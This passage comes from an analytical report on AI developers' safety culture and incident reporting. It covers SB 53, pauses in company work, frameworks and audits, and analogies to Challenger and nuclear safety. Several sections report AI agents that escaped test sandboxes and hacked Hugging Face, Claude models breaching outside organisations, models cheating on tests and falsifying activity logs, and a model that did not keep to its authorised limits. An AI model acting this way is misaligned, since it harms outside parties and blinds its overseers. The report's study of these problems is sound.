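| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 10 August | A California official says the law did not require a report |
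| 26 August | Outside investigators publish their findings |

OpenAI went public a day after it made the connection. By then, Hugging Face had detected, stopped and announced the attack, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. OpenAI could hardly have kept the incident secret for long. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had been in contact with law enforcement and other authorities, but KQED does not report when that contact began.

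The activity in May raises a more serious question about culture. It would look like a failure of culture if managers understood then that agents were getting past their controls and testing continued anyway, but closer to a failure of knowledge if staff saw only oddities that nobody had connected. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thinks OpenAI had red flags and "continued business as usual".

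Two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, could describe in detail what the agents did, but not whether managers had ignored a warning. OpenAI limited their access to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. At its request, they also agreed not to assess how well its safeguards had worked, how extensive the security failures were, or how effectively the company had investigated and corrected them. California's attorney general has announced his own investigation, which may be able to go further.

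Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during badly configured security tests. Anadolu Agency reported that the tests went back to April, so the public learned of the earliest about three months late, although Anthropic may not have noticed a breach when it happened. In September Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the May hijacking of a German website, which OpenAI had not disclosed.

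Meta has also disclosed an incident of this kind. Other developers may have had no such incidents, failed to detect them, or chosen not to disclose them. As with the hospital units that Amy Edmondson studied, the companies with the most recorded incidents are not necessarily the least safe. Disclosing a breach also exposes a company to investigations that a silent competitor avoids, which is a reason to make disclosure compulsory for all companies.

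### What California received

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. According to Mission Local, the law did not cover the incidents at Anthropic and Meta or the German website either.

Arnold and Llerena explain that the Hugging Face attack could have qualified as a reportable incident only under the category for a model that deceives its developer. KQED reported that the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running, but Arnold and Llerena think this is less clear, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking skill, not to provoke deception. They think it is harder to show that the attack "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", since nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited. They object that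 officials may be unable to judge whether an incident is that serious until they receive a report on it.

Nobody outside the state government can tell how many reports the office has received. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes a portal where developers and the public can submit reports confidentially, but gives no totals. A developer may have reported one of these incidents voluntarily. The office's first annual report is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

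A wider reporting duty might have made little difference to how quickly officials heard about the Hugging Face incident. SB 53's 15-day deadline, counted from 20 July, would have expired on 4 August, when the public had known for two weeks. The duty could have mattered much more in May, if the irregular activity then was serious enough to report. The report's content would matter too. Arnold and Llerena say the state laws require little more than a date and a short summary. They want regulators to be able to ask how the company detected a breach and whether it should have recognised earlier incidents as warnings.

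OpenAI asked California in August to strengthen the law. It proposed requiring developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could breach another company's systems, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The company had opposed SB 1047, a stricter state bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. It may have changed its mind because of the attack, and it may also prefer a rule that binds its competitors over a voluntary practice that only it follows.

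In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes, including reports on "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The recommendations came out on 18 November. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists wider incident reporting, baseline standards set by the state, independent testing throughout model development and the power to order an immediate shutdown. These would add the duty to act that SB 53 mostly lacks, but the legislature would have to pass them first.

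### Work that the companies stopped

Developers have also acted on their own findings, sometimes by delaying major work. The day before OpenAI acknowledged the Hugging Face attack, it disclosed that it had paused a different unreleased model, which had escaped its test environment and posted material on a public website. In August it announced a two-week pause in some training of its newest models, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. At the end of August, Anthropic said that it had halted outside security tests and had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

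In late September OpenAI went further and paused most work in which its most capable models could use outside tools. Reuters then relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company had shelved the public release, planned for October, of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

| Decision | What came before it | What might explain it |
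|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pauses | The Hugging Face attack and worldwide publicity | Publicity, fear of liability, concern about another attack |
| Anthropic's August pauses | Its disclosure that its models had breached three organisations | The same pressures |
| OpenAI's September pause | An agent evaded internet restrictions during training, and the press reported that others had probed government websites | An internal finding, publicity or both |
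| Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal tests | An internal finding, although officials were already investigating the company |

No law required any of these decisions. SB 53's fines for breaking a published framework may have had some indirect influence, but they are trivial compared with the cost of delaying a major model. Written promises do not explain much either. According to KQED, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that rates AI companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier promises to pause if a model approached certain danger levels. At least two of the four still paused work afterwards.

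Both companies probably paused in August because of publicity and fear of further harm. They had just unintentionally broken into other people's computers, and a second attack during an investigation could have been ruinous. OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence that an internal finding can change a decision, because the company seems to have stopped a planned product over a test result before customers had it. But OpenAI was under intense scrutiny at the time, so the decision isn't evidence of what it would have done under less scrutiny.

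Sceptics can add that pauses of a few weeks cost companies of this size little and improve their image. Supporters can reply that even a short delay may lose customers to a competitor in a fast-moving market, and that managers at Thiokol and NASA would not accept a delay of even a few days. The decisions were safer whatever the motive. It will be easier to judge whether safety culture also changed after the investigations end, when a safety team next asks for a delay that nobody outside the company has heard about.

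### What the safety frameworks promise

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic comparison of what developers promise in writing. The researchers, from the non-profit SaferAI, scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. On each criterion, a framework could score from 0 per cent, for no mention, to 100 per cent, for an exemplary commitment. One researcher first assessed most criteria, another covered governance, and two more checked the scores for consistency. The team published the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores.

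Risk culture belongs to the governance part of the assessment, along with decision-making, internal challenge, audit, oversight by the board and transparency.

| Company | Overall score | Governance score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% |
| Median of all 12 | 18% | 20% |
| A company with the best existing provision on every criterion | 54% | 75% |

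The gap between the median company and the best existing practice was largest in governance. Companies could therefore improve quickly by copying one another, without any new research. Only Anthropic described in detail an executive responsible for risk, and seven of the 12 companies did not mention internal audit at all. Many frameworks left it unclear who made the final decision or could veto a release. Without such provisions, a safety team overruled by a manager may have nobody to appeal to. The frameworks often used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development.

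The study measures documents, which can make a company's conduct look better or worse than it is. A company with good habits may write little down, perhaps on its lawyers' advice, while another may make promises it doesn't keep. xAI, for example, released its Grok 4 model without the accompanying safety document, although its framework committed it to sharing test results. The study also credits companies for having a process without assessing whether it works.

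There are also reasons to be cautious about the rankings. The study discloses that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an AI company that came third. Other assessors have ranked Google DeepMind well above Meta, mostly because they also considered published research and other evidence of practice. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the framework on which its score is based. The broad finding that governance commitments were thin does not depend on the exact order.

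### A proposal for auditing culture

Auditors could examine matters that cannot be scored from public documents. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (January 2026) proposed that independent auditors should assess whole companies as well as individual models. Auditors would interview staff, read governance records, and periodically examine slow-changing matters such as safety culture. A new release or a serious incident would prompt an additional review, and automated monitoring would cover the parts of a system that change daily.

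Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI developers. The lowest matches the best current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. The proposal recommends that the leading developers soon move to the second level, where auditors would see more confidential information and take less on trust. Auditors at the highest level could rule out serious deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible.

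The restrictions on the Hugging Face investigation show why the terms of access matter. Under this proposal, auditors could widen their inquiry as they found problems. The company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. An auditor who found signs of trouble in May could then ask who had seen them and what those people did.

The usual doubts about audits still apply. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise", a problem similar to what Michael Power found in other fields. An auditor paid by the company it examines also has a reason to be lenient, so they recommend disclosing financial ties, stopping companies from shopping for a favourable auditor and exploring other ways to pay auditors. Several contributors to the paper work for organisations that evaluate AI systems and might gain business from such a scheme. Nobody has yet shown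 that auditors could agree on how good an AI company's culture is. The NRC's regional offices, which had much longer experience, had trouble applying the same standards even to minor equipment faults.

### What staff have said in public

Employees at AI companies have been unusually willing to criticise the industry publicly. According to Mission Local, more than 1,000 people at leading developers signed a letter in 2026 calling for slower development. An Anthropic researcher resigned in September, warning that the technology could "kill all humans", and some of his former colleagues agreed. These statements show that many employees are worried, but they concern the industry's pace more than particular findings that managers rejected. The letter also doesn't show what employees who did not sign it think.

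Ariel Herbert-Voss, OpenAI's first security employee, told KQED that the work there included considering what would happen when models could cheat their way through the computer systems around them. Herbert-Voss thought the problem very hard to defend against and gave it as one reason for leaving to start a security company. This suggests that someone at OpenAI foresaw the general hazard, but not that managers refused a particular request to deal with it. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told NPR that the only people checking the safety systems are those who make money from them. He left before the company flagged the Tumbler Ridge account and now helps run a non-profit that studies AI risks.

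The best-documented complaints of intimidation come from people outside the AI companies. After SB 53 passed, Calvin said that OpenAI had used a subpoena to demand his messages about the bill, including any with former OpenAI employees. The head of another advocacy group, the Midas Project, received a similar demand. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports Kwon's reply that the subpoenas were ordinary evidence-gathering in OpenAI's lawsuit with Elon Musk, and that the company wanted to know whether competitors were funding its critics. Even if that is true, employees who heard about the demands might have become more reluctant to speak to lawmakers.

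Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, objected publicly to the subpoenas "at what is possibly a risk to my whole career". His remark can support either view of the company, since a senior employee felt able to criticise it publicly but thought he might lose his job for it. As with complaints to the nuclear regulator, frequent public dissent may mean employees have given up on internal channels. An anonymous survey that asked staff at every developer the same questions, including what happened after they last raised a concern, would be much more informative than counting letters and resignations.

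### How far older industries are a guide

AI companies most resemble older industries in how their people deal with bad news. At AI companies, as at Thiokol and BP, the people who find a hazard usually do not make the final decision, and the decision-makers have schedules and competitors to consider. Outsiders also depend on the company for information.

There may also be a parallel with normalisation of deviance. According to Arnold and Llerena, METR reported some months before the Hugging Face attack that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests. The attack was itself an attempt to cheat on a test. When cheating is common and has so far harmed nobody, engineers may come to treat it as a nuisance, much as NASA's engineers came to accept damaged O-rings. No published evidence shows that OpenAI's staff reasoned this way.

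The comparison is weaker on timing because AI systems change much faster than shuttles or reactors. A shuttle or reactor keeps largely the same design for decades, so a repair made this year will still matter in ten years. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit of an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, because the company keeps changing the model and the software around it. If a regulator took as long to act as the FAA took to make safety management systems compulsory, the models it set out to supervise would no longer be in use. But culture changes more slowly than software, so a good assessment of how managers respond to warnings may stay useful after the models it covered are retired.

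AI developers also have few agreed standards, whereas a nuclear inspector can check a test result against a fixed limit. Stelling and colleagues found that every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept, and that many relied on words nobody can measure, such as "severe". A manager who overrules a safety team may therefore sincerely believe the model is safe enough, and the team may have no accepted figure to cite against him. Boisjoly faced a similar problem to the team's when he could not quantify his concern about the cold.

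Older industries learned much of what they know from accidents, but Stelling and colleagues argue that AI developers may not be able to, because some of the possible harms would be irreversible or worldwide. Models may also hide dangerous abilities during tests, which industrial equipment cannot do. According to Mission Local, the agents that attacked Hugging Face falsified parts of their activity logs. A company with an honest workforce and a strict duty to report could still send regulators false information if a model had misled its testers.

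The Challenger engineers were arguing about a launch at a known time, and a delay would have kept the crew safe. AI systems, however, can cause harm before a company releases them. OpenAI's agents attacked another company during a test, before any public release of the most capable model involved. Rules that focus on the decision to release would miss such hazards.

AI developers may have an advantage over the nuclear industry because they have many close calls to study, while nuclear regulators had far fewer in the industry's early years. The Californian government counted dozens of recent cases in which models escaped from tests or exploited weaknesses in outside systems, and few of the known cases did lasting damage. Developers could learn a great deal from these incidents if they shared the details, as airlines do through NASA's reporting system, but for now each company mostly decides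 what to tell the others.
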